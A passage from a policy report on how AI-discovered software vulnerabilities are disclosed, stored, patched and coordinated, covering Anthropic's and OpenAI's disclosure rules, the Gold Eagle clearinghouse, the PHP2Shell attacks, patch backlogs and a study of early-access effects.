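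They recommend that a government seek guarantees of notice and consultation, use at least two suppliers, store an open-weight model on machines it controls, and rehearse switching to a backup. They estimate that the machines would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a model is harder than downloading it, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

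Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, though they acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case. The June interruption could have been an aberration, since most access returned within three weeks. But even a brief interruption matters when the lead is short. A defender with a five-day head start who loses the model for 19 days mid-search ends up 14 days behind.

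With an open-weight fallback, that defender could keep working but wouldn't regain its head start, because attackers can download the same model. For a government that wants a head start, guaranteed access to a closed model is more useful than a stored copy of an open one. Anthropic's October terms don't guarantee access. The company may narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies, and the US government takes part in reviewing the top tier.

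### Criteria for judging a selection

Someone who has to approve or challenge a list of members could ask the following.

- **How many other people does each member protect?** The number of people who depend on its software matters more than the size of the organisation. A two-person project whose code runs inside thousands of products may deserve a place before a large bank that will search only its own systems.
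- **How fast does the member turn a finding into an installed fix?** Commey suggests tying early access to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. A developer could then give the place of a member that only collects findings to someone else.
- **Who is the best applicant still outside, and does it need the model itself?** For a town council, a search by an approved security firm may be quicker and safer than an account.
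- **Can the member keep its account and its findings safe?** Anthropic requires background checks and managed devices for its higher tiers. A waiver for an important member would put everyone else's unfixed flaws at risk.
- **Who decides, and what do they gain?** A developer that also sells the model has a reason to favour large customers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work, which would reduce the conflict of interest if that body also controlled admission.
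- **What happens if access stops?** A member abroad needs to know how much notice it would get, whether it could finish repairs already under way, and which model it would use the next morning.

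## Holding knowledge of unfixed flaws

A developer that searches widely used software with a leading model soon knows of more flaws than anyone can fix. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate findings from its searches of open-source projects. Subtracting the published count at each stage from the count at the previous stage gives a rough inventory of the findings that had not reached the next stage.

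| State of the finding | Number | Who knows the details |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside Anthropic has checked it | About 28,400 | Anthropic |
| An outside firm has confirmed it, but the maintainer has no report | Up to 4,147 | Anthropic and the firm |
| The maintainer has a report, but there is no known patch | 4,458 | Anthropic, the maintainer and often a firm |
| The maintainer has patched it | 629 | Anyone who studies the patch |

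The remaining 367 were false alarms. The second row gives a maximum because maintainers already knew about some of the confirmed flaws. The inventory leaves out flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found in their own products.

For comparison, Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, held only dozens of flaws (Fortune, 2016). The NSA keeps flaws that it can use in operations, while many of those Anthropic holds may be harmless, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. Still, a thief with a strong model could pick the best of Anthropic's several thousand flaws and build exploits for them.

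Human review limits how fast Anthropic can report flaws, so a bigger search doesn't get more of them fixed. It does let the company report the worst ones first, but every finding added to the queue makes the list more worth stealing. A developer with months of unreviewed findings could reasonably slow its search, or limit it to the most exposed software, until the reviewers catch up.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

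No general law sets the deadlines in the table below. The two companies chose them and can change them.

| Situation | Anthropic, reports sent in 2026 | Anthropic, reports sent from January 1, 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw without a fix | Public after 90 days | Public after 30 days | No fixed deadline |
| Any other flaw without a fix | Public after 90 days | Public after 45 days | No fixed deadline |
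| Patch available | Full details about 45 days later | Full details 30 days later | No fixed deadline |
| No answer from the maintainer | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | May tell government agencies or the public |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | May publish |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) justifies the shorter deadlines by rediscovery, which the company sees more often as models improve. If other searchers find 1% of the flaws on a list each month, they will have found about 3% after 90 days. If they find 20% a month, they will have found almost half after 90 days but only a fifth after 30. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, is shortening its deadline more slowly, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google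 Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026).

The drawback is that many fixes take longer than 30 days. In the Zero Day Initiative's advisories, the median was around 100 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. Anthropic also promises to agree on a pace before sending one project a large batch, and to negotiate longer timelines for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards.

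Because the rules change at the turn of the year, a serious flaw reported later can have an earlier deadline. If Anthropic reports one on December 31, 2026, the maintainer has until March 31, but if it reports the same flaw a day later, the maintainer has until January 31.

A larger gap is that the deadline runs from when Anthropic sends the report, so confirmed flaws still waiting for a report have no deadline, although Anthropic aims to notify maintainers as soon as it can. Anthropic has also let its own deadlines pass. In June, the security company VulnCheck identified ten findings that were still unpublished after 90 days. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers 30 more days. Waiting may have been right for each program's users, but it gives maintainers reason to expect that a deadline will move.

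By early November, maintainers had not answered 1,452 (29%) of Anthropic's 5,087 reports. If a coordinator can't reach them either, Anthropic plans to publish when the deadline passes. Publishing exposes a flaw to attackers that may never be fixed, but it also lets users remove or shield the program. This seems more worthwhile for an abandoned program with a few known users than for one built into thousands of products, whose users may not know they have it.

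OpenAI normally waits for the maintainer's consent before publishing a flaw, which protects users from early publication but puts less pressure on a slow vendor. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lets the company bypass a maintainer who doesn't respond or is unlikely to act. OpenAI's disclosure staff also check whether the company itself uses the flawed product and alert the relevant teams if it does. Any company would want to do this, and it lets the finder protect itself before the vendor's other customers hear about the flaw.

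Members of an early-access program also hold knowledge of unfixed flaws. In May, Anthropic allowed Project Glasswing's partners to share their findings outside the program. Quartz (2026) reported that lawmakers had pressed for this, arguing that the restrictions put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Sharing warns more defenders, but each new recipient could leak the information.

### Publishing a fingerprint instead of the flaw

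While flaws are unfixed, a developer can publish totals without helping attackers much, but outsiders have to trust those totals. Anthropic offers partial proof through a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries in early November.

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to a long document. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure:

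1. Anthropic writes up the flaw in a standard format, calculates the hash and publishes it with a date.
2. After it has told the maintainer, it adds the discovery date and the severity ratings, but not the name of the project.
3. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and releases the original document. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

A match between a document and its hash proves that Anthropic had written the document by the time the hash appeared. The date beside the hash is weaker evidence, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash appeared. An outside body could solve that problem by saving a copy of the ledger every day. The ledger can't prove that Anthropic listed every flaw it found, or that nobody used one in the meantime.

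### Guarding the list

OpenAI handles its reports through a mailing list with restricted access. Anthropic works with six outside security firms, so parts of its list of unfixed flaws are on the systems of at least seven organisations before any maintainer receives a report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives some idea of how much Anthropic alone had to repair, but the figure doesn't show how many of those issues could have exposed the list.

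There is little public evidence that such lists have been stolen, though companies have reasons not to disclose thefts. The best comparison is probably a breach at Mozilla, which announced in 2015 that an intruder had used a stolen password to read its private records of Firefox flaws. Of the 53 severe flaws in those records, ten were still unfixed when the intruder saw them, and Mozilla believed the intruder had used what they learned to attack Firefox users. Former Microsoft employees told Reuters in 2017 that hackers had reached Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws in 2013. Both lists were much smaller targets than a store filled by thousands of AI agents. No similar theft from Anthropic or OpenAI is publicly known, but their large stores are less than a year old.

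Governments have lost more dangerous material than a developer's list of unfixed flaws, which mostly contains descriptions and tests that trigger the flaws. In 2016, someone published finished NSA exploits for network equipment, and Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet had to issue patches (eWeek, *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?*). In *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2016) blames the agency for breaking its promise to warn American companies about the flaws it found. If attackers have a model that can write exploits in hours, the difference between a list and finished exploits gives defenders less time than it did in 2016.

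The most reliable protection is to get flaws fixed, which shortens the list. Until then, a developer can store working exploits separately from reports, show each outside firm only its own share of the list, and delete what it no longer needs.

### A weakness in mathematics

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at the two companies made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

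The government had already warned about the discoveries on December 2. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics that the discoveries don't affect.

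With an ordinary software flaw, the code doesn't do what the programmer intended, so the vendor can correct it and ship an update. A flaw in a cryptographic method affects every correct implementation, so the only full repair is to replace the method. A browser can't switch alone, because the website at the other end must support the new method too. Certificates, payment cards and devices with the old method built into their chips may all need replacing, and the NSA warns of costly hardware purchases for organisations that delay.

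Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what is wrong and are hurrying, but they still expect fixing their own systems to take until the first half of 2027. That period ends on June 30, 2027, 207 days after their statement. The upper end of AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag is about 210 days. Although that estimate covers hacking rather than mathematics, it suggests that there is little time to spare. US government agencies are slower still. A presidential order from June requires them to protect the key exchanges of their most important systems by 2030, digital signatures by 2031, and everything else by 2035.

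Replacing an encryption method cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA believes that adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now to read it later. A head start no longer helps protect a diplomatic cable recorded in 2024, and its exposure will matter only if someone still cares about the contents when the encryption method fails.

### What two finds imply about a third

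Two companies making such a discovery at about the same time suggests that it did not take extraordinary luck. A simple rule from statistics gives a sense of scale. It assumes that every comparable developer has the same chance of success, and that nobody knew anything about that chance beforehand:

chance that the next developer succeeds = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

If only Anthropic and OpenAI tried, another developer's chance of success is 3/4. If five developers tried and the other three failed, it is 3/7, or 43%. The second calculation matters because companies don't announce that they found nothing, though a spy agency that found something wouldn't announce it either. The rule also treats all developers as alike, but one with a weaker model or fewer cryptographers would have a lower chance.

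It is unclear from the joint statement whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, it is probably one of the easier ones to find, and a third searcher with a similar model would likely find it too. If they found different weaknesses, there are probably more, and a third searcher may find one that neither company knows about.

Withholding the methods still delays rivals, who have to redo the work. But they now know there is something to find and have hints about where to look. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and that he advised organisations to assume anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. Those two families protect most web traffic and online banking. The NSA issued guidance telling operators to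 remove several widely used cryptographic methods, without indicating that anyone had broken them.

The companies could hardly have avoided giving such hints. Without a public warning, few organisations would pay for an early replacement, and a vague warning would have been easy to ignore. Withholding the dates of discovery is harder to justify. It may keep rivals from learning how quickly the newest models made progress, which would help them plan, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the companies told the government as promptly as they claim.

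Google DeepMind was more open about two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, which its AI agents found under the guidance of human experts. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one gets around older protections for digital signatures and the other concerns breaking 1024-bit keys in bulk. Naming the target was much safer in this case because longer keys have been standard for years, and anyone still using 1024 bits can act on the warning at once. The same announcement about a method that most of the world still depends on would have helped attackers for years before most defenders could respond.

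### Gold Eagle

The US government wants a larger role in handling AI-found flaws. On July 14, 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of them, and promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before". The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with help from CISA and the departments of defense and homeland security.

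The clearinghouse is meant to work as follows:

1. Officials coordinate who scans which software, so that several teams don't search the same code while nobody searches the rest.
2. Companies and researchers send in what their models find. Participation is voluntary.
3. Gold Eagle merges duplicate reports, checks that the flaws are real and ranks them.
4. It passes selected reports to VINCE, an existing platform that CISA runs with Carnegie Mellon University, where finders and vendors work on a fix in private.
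5. Vendors, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure receive the details and the patches.

Step three could help a great deal. Volunteers who maintain open-source software get overlapping reports from several AI companies, and one checked report would save them work. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. When it launched, it was already collecting reports of flaws, but its administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks.

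By August, many specialists were sceptical of the program. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said the government had overstated what the program could do, though they thought it might help organisations decide what to patch first. Industry had also started similar efforts. Cybersecurity Dive describes Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, and Athena, led by the security vendor Chainguard, both of which focus on open-source software. A maintainer could therefore have to respond to three clearinghouses.

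Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw that has no fix yet, because the legal protection is unclear. The Gold Eagle program relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share threat information from some lawsuits and regulatory penalties. The law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and a White House official said the program would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, suggests that contract terms could provide some protection if the law lapses or doesn't cover a particular kind of sharing. A company should settle the question of legal protection with its lawyers before it sends a list of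 unfixed flaws.

### Who should hold the list?

An AI developer that keeps its own list of unfixed flaws has a commercial interest in it, because large totals advertise its model and early knowledge helps its security teams and paying partners. The developer also faces few consequences if it handles the list badly. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to depart from its policy and says nobody may rely on it, so a vendor whose flaw leaks can't base a claim on the policy.

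A government has a different conflict, because some of its agencies break into foreign systems. The law firm Steptoe points out that the order behind Gold Eagle makes the NSA's director and the defense secretary members of the clearinghouse. They may help the defenders, since the NSA knows a lot about attacks, but a foreign vendor will wonder whether the government will help fix a flaw in its product or use it in an operation. Government storage isn't obviously safer, either. Luta Security, a company that advises on disclosure, says that CISA left keys to its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

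The Internet Governance Project (2026) objects to state clearinghouses altogether and prefers decentralised disclosure, in which developers and vendors deal directly with each other under shared norms. Decentralised disclosure is the better starting point for ordinary software flaws, because only the maintainer needs the details to fix a flaw, and a thief who broke into a central store would get everything at once. Duplicate reports are a real drawback, but a clearinghouse could catch many of them by comparing short descriptions, without collecting working exploits.

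Developers can still bend their own rules when disclosure is decentralised, so an independent body would be useful. It could keep a dated copy of every developer's ledger, inspect a random sample of findings, and publish how many reports are late. It wouldn't need to hold the flaws themselves. To be credible, it would need funding from several sources, staff from several countries, and the right to inspect findings that a developer has not yet reported.

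The cryptographic weaknesses are harder to fit into this arrangement because there is no single maintainer to tell. Governments set many of the standards and run some of the oldest systems, so it made sense to inform one of them early. Independent experts could also have a role. Before publishing separate research on a family of post-quantum methods, Anthropic showed it to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group. But one mathematical idea may fit on a few pages, so it is harder to divide among many holders than a long list of flaws, and anyone who understands it can pass it on. The Financial Times reported the two companies' role on December 3, two days before they confirmed it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

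Foreign users had the least say in how the companies handled the discovery. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya uses much the same cryptography, but no published rule entitled its government to a briefing. A developer could promise in advance to tell a fixed list of national cybersecurity agencies within a set number of days of telling its own government. A longer list would increase the risk of a leak, and some of those agencies also work with spies. But governments on the list could start planning to replace their cryptography before the public warning, and those left off would know that they needed another source of early warnings.

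## Getting fixes written and installed in time

Reporting a flaw protects nobody until a developer fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects probably provides the best public record of how many findings get that far. The figures below are from May 22, 2026, about six weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
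|---|---|---|
| The model suspects a flaw of any severity | 23,019 | – |
| The model rates it high or critical | 6,202 | 27% |
| An outside firm or Anthropic's staff have assessed it | 1,752 | 28% |
| The flaw is real | 1,587 | 91% |
| The assessors agree that it is high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |
| The maintainer has a report | 530 | See below |
| The maintainer has patched it | 75 | 14% |

Only some of the drops in the table are delays. The 27% reflects Anthropic's decision to deal with the worst flaws first, and the 69% reflects corrections to the model's ratings. The 28% is a backlog, because nobody had yet checked the other 4,450 findings.

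The 530 reports are not simply a part of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. They include 175 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an independent check. That leaves 355 checked reports, equal to about a third of the confirmed flaws. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for a report. (The two numbers add up to slightly more than 1,094, probably because Anthropic used maintainers' own severity ratings where it had them.)

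Anthropic gave three reasons why only 75 flaws had a patch. First, most reports were still well within the 90-day deadline. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic learns of those fixes only if its own scans detect them. Third, maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it is a poor guide to how long the other 86% will take.

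### The count in November

By November 2, every report sent by May 22 had passed the 90-day mark, so the later figures help distinguish the first reason from the third. Both the earlier and later figures cover flaws of all severities.

| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
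| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share doubled, so the May figure was early. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 970 of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch 164 days later. Some of those may not need a patch, since Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. Still, duplicates and uncounted patches would have to be very common to explain the whole gap.

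Maintainers patched about three of the reported flaws a day over those 164 days. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

Waiting to report also wastes work. VulnCheck identified 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic told the maintainer.

### Why maintainers are slow

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic has sent each project between seven and eight reports on average, but some projects get far more, Anthropic is only one of the companies searching for flaws, and many maintainers do this work in their spare time.

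The hardest part is often deciding whether a report matters. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how this changed at curl, the project Stenberg leads. Early AI reports were often entirely made up, and curl stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. Most reports are now technically sound, but many more arrive. Each takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Many describe ordinary bugs with no effect on security. Once the team confirms a flaw, fixing it is usually quick, but the reports rarely include a fix.

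Other projects still get many low-quality AI submissions. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey that found these submissions affected large projects most. Maintainers of those projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

Checking reports before sending them appears to help, since maintainers have fixed a much larger share of the reports that an outside firm reviewed than of those that Anthropic sent directly. The reviewed flaws may also have been more serious, which would explain part of the difference. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which engineers reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. That still averages more than 16 reports per project, but a small team can work through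 that many.

### Microsoft's backlog

Companies that own their code and pay their engineers can patch flaws faster. In three weeks, businesses used Anthropic's public Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Pesoli and colleagues note that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. Mozilla had connected the AI search for bugs to its existing systems for removing duplicates, testing patches and preparing releases.

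Microsoft had more trouble, according to the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, which viewed a recording of an internal meeting from mid-May. In April, Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, which companies and governments use to store and share documents. It found still more in the first half of May. About 50 Microsoft employees had access to the model, and a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" because it found flaws faster than they could fix them.

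Microsoft's SharePoint team planned to fix critical flaws first, important ones from August, and then roughly 300 moderate ones. Yet a manager told the meeting to treat May 31 as the day the rest of the world would catch up. By that forecast, attackers would have at least two months to find the important flaws before Microsoft began fixing them. The date proved too pessimistic for open-weight models, since the first one that likely matched Mythos Preview came out in November.

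Microsoft told ProPublica that fast exploitation was nothing new and that the remarks reflected its sense of urgency. It declined to say how many of the flaws it had fixed since, so outsiders can count only the fixes it releases. A year ago, it released around 100 a month. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November, together almost half of the year's total. Microsoft is clearly fixing flaws much faster, but outsiders can't tell whether the backlog is shrinking without knowing how many new flaws it learns of each month.

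Fixing the most severe flaws first can leave minor ones open for attackers to combine. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic who was formerly chief AI officer at the NSA, told ProPublica that an attacker can turn four minor flaws into a serious attack, and that Microsoft may therefore be underrating them. Nguyen wants companies to assign staff to every level of severity. That is reasonable if they hire more people, but with a fixed number of engineers it would delay the critical fixes. A first step that would take less staff time is to have an AI model test which minor flaws can be combined, and give only those higher priority.

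### Between the fix and the user

A fix can exist for a long time before users can install it. Developers normally fix the newest code first, and may never copy the fix into the older versions that most people run. Bressers (2026) says in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that finding these missing fixes used to be very hard and is now very easy. Easier searching helps attackers as well as defenders.

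Chainguard found many such cases through its Athena clearinghouse. In *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026), Chainguard says that projects often repaired these flaws years ago without requesting a CVE, so security scanners don't flag them. Projects usually decline to repair old versions and tell users to upgrade. Chainguard decided to publish patches for those who can't upgrade yet, starting with about 50 minor flaws.

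Many companies take weeks or months to install a patch once it is released, according to Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*. Even official deadlines can be long. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, reports that on November 10 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Outlook email program that attackers were already using, and that CISA gave US federal agencies until the end of the month, up to 20 days, to install the fix.

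Attackers can be much faster, as they were with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, which runs nearly 70% of websites.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Researchers find several bugs in PHP, which nobody fixes because they seem impossible to exploit |
| Earlier in 2026 | The security firm Calif builds working exploits with the help of AI and tells the PHP Foundation |
| Following months | Large web hosts receive fixes in private |
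| October 17 | First attempted attacks |
| October 21 | PHP releases the fix, governments and companies take websites offline, and attack attempts multiply |
| October 30 | No wave of mass break-ins has followed, but many servers remain unpatched |

The first attack therefore came four days before the public fix, going by the dates in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Whittaker (2026) suggests in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the early attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found the flaws themselves. Less skilled attackers joined within a day of the public warning, using tools they had built with AI. Greig (2026) reports in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that none of these less skilled attackers had succeeded at that point.

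It helped that the flaws were unusually hard to exploit and that the biggest hosts had installed the fix before anyone else could study it. Giving large hosts the fix early could work again for other software that a few large companies run on behalf of everyone else. It is less useful for programs on millions of separate office computers, because a fix shared secretly with all their owners would leak.

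### When more patches mean more danger

The Firefox tests showed that AI can now turn a published fix into an exploit quickly and cheaply. Attackers may not need the fix at all. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from other public clues about a flaw, which weakens the custom of keeping flaws secret until a fix is ready.

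A simple formula shows why the number of patches matters to slow users:

published fixes not yet installed = fixes released per month × months taken to install them

A year ago, if a company needed one month to install Microsoft's updates, attackers could study about 100 fixes that it had not yet installed. In November 2026, they could study 1,093. To get back to an average of 100, the company would have to install updates in under three days.

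This exaggerates the problem somewhat. No company runs every Microsoft product, and one download contains many fixes, so eleven times as many fixes don't mean eleven times as much work. The flaws also existed before the patches did, and a capable attacker might have found them anyway. But an attacker needs only one good flaw, and a longer list of fixes offers more to choose from. Users who update within a day gain from every fix, but those who never update still have the same flaws, which attackers can now find by studying the fixes.

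Withholding patches to protect slow users would leave everyone exposed to attackers with strong models of their own. Vendors can reduce the harm more safely by shortening the time between putting a fix into public code and shipping it.

### Remedies and their limits

**AI-drafted patches** save the least time where maintainers are busiest. Chainguard says its project has produced more than 2,000 patches and writing them was never the bottleneck. OpenAI's Linux run also ended with far more draft patches than accepted fixes. A maintainer still has to check that a patch removes the flaw and doesn't break something else. A draft is more useful when it comes with a test that fails before the change and passes after it, because the maintainer can then check at least the first of these in minutes.

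**Paid maintainers** would help check reports. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, argues that companies should contribute money and staff to the projects they rely on. The PHP Foundation has one full-time staff member, according to a Reuters interview that Whittaker cites.

Fixing the flaws would cost little by the standards of AI companies. If an experienced developer needed two days to assess each of the 4,458 unpatched flaws and write and release a fix, clearing the list would take about 41 years of one person's work, at 220 working days a year. At $200,000 a year per developer, that would cost about $8 million. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to the search for flaws.

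Funding can't get the flaws fixed immediately, though. They are spread over hundreds of separate projects, and a newcomer may need months to earn the existing maintainers' trust. Some volunteers have other jobs they don't want to leave. Funding therefore works best if it starts before the reports arrive, and a developer planning a large search could include maintainers' time in its budget.

**Automatic updates** remove the user's delay almost entirely. They suit browsers and phones, where a bad update is usually just a nuisance. In a hospital, an update that stops a machine working can be as harmful as an attack. A faulty automatic update can also hit every customer at once. In July 2024, one from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Vendors can limit the damage by sending an update to a small share of machines first, though the rest then wait a few hours or days for it.

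**Shorter test cycles** make sense for organisations that can't accept automatic updates, and Anthropic advises them to spend less time testing and installing patches. The right length depends on whether a faulty patch or an unpatched flaw is the greater risk. A week of testing may be sensible for a payroll server that only three people can reach, but for a public website it now probably adds more risk than it removes.

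**Defenses that don't depend on one patch** give people more time to write and install fixes. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, a second login step besides the password, and detailed logs. During the PHP emergency, Cloudflare added firewall rules to block attacks before they reached its customers' websites. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reports that the rules were active by 3:02 a.m. UTC on the day of the release. The rules gave those customers some protection while they updated. They didn't protect websites that don't use such a service, and an attacker may find a variation that a rule doesn't recognise.

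Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting firm Accenture told Alspach that about 80% of client conversations were at first about patching faster, but about 80% are now about rethinking the whole approach. Accenture sells that kind of advice, but the reasoning is sound. An organisation with hundreds of patches to install should first deal with the flaws that an attacker can reach. A flaw in a web server behind a good firewall rule can often wait longer than a less serious flaw on a machine open to the internet.

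### Equipment that cannot be updated

Some machines will never get a fix. The flaws affect every PHP version from the past decade, but PHP 8.1 and older versions no longer receive updates. Website owners can usually move to a newer version, though they may have to rewrite part of the site. Upgrading is often impossible for owners of devices with PHP built in. The security commentator Sanabria lists 12-year-old home routers, storage boxes and company appliances among the places where PHP runs.

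Sanabria considers such devices low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them. So the best immediate step for most owners is to find these machines, disconnect them from the internet, and allow connections only from the few computers that need them. A hospital could let its old scanner send images to one server and block all its other connections.

Isolation is weaker against an attacker who is already inside the network. Someone who breaks into a receptionist's computer that can reach the scanner can try to exploit the scanner's old flaws. The best models can now complete long attacks of this kind on simulated networks, so an owner should not treat an internal network as safe.

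Replacement is the only permanent remedy, but it takes years and may cost more than a small hospital or water company can afford. Buyers can avoid adding to the problem by asking, before they sign, how long the manufacturer will supply security fixes. If a hospital keeps a scanner for five years after the fixes stop, attackers can search its unchanged software with every new AI model released in that time.

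## Checking whether early access protected anyone

Early access works if defenders fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Counting the fixed flaws can't show this, because attackers never use most flaws.

Suppose a vendor with early access fixes 1,000 flaws in a program. Without the fixes, attackers would have found and used ten of them over the next year. Four in five users install the fixes in time, so early access protects them from all ten. But attackers also study the fixes, build exploits for three of the other 990 flaws and use them against the remaining users, who are worse off than they would have been without early access. If attackers would have used none of the 1,000 flaws without the fixes, the vendor could still announce 1,000 fixes, but they would have protected nobody and left the slowest users worse off.

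### The rise in published flaws

Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 major software organisations published. There were about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, while the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490. Epoch AI notes that part of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws.

The increase has continued since. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers everyone who issues CVE records, reports 5,649 records for April and 17,223 for November. Critical flaws peaked at 1,814 in August and fell to 1,439 in November. This could be an early sign that the worst flaws are running out, but the number of records without a severity rating more than doubled over the same months, so some critical flaws may be unrated.

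### Thirteen firms with the model and 267 without it

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) looks at what happened to both attackers and defenders. It covers 177,104 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. It follows 13 firms with early access, the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing and IBM, which joined in May. It mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, which could not use any of Anthropic's models.

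Disclosures were rising in much of the industry, so comparing the 13 firms before and after they got access would be misleading. Mosk instead measures how much faster disclosures grew at those firms than at the Chinese firms, and attributes the difference to access. As an invented example, if disclosures grew by 10% at a typical Chinese firm and by 142% at a typical firm with access, then access multiplied disclosures by 2.42 ÷ 1.10 = 2.2, an increase of 120%.

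The method assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Project Glasswing. Nobody can check that directly, but two tests support it. The groups had grown at similar rates in the months before the partners got the model. Mosk also ran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

The real estimate for the six months after the launch is also about 120%, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month on top of the usual 29. High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, about doubled, so the model's use went well beyond memory errors. Most of the extra flaws also seem to be new discoveries. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas clearing a backlog of old reports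 would have raised it.

The firms did not get slower at fixing flaws outsiders reported through the Zero Day Initiative. But this measure covers only flaws the firms have fixed and disclosed. Across the 13 firms, the extra disclosures come to about 470 a month, while Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so.

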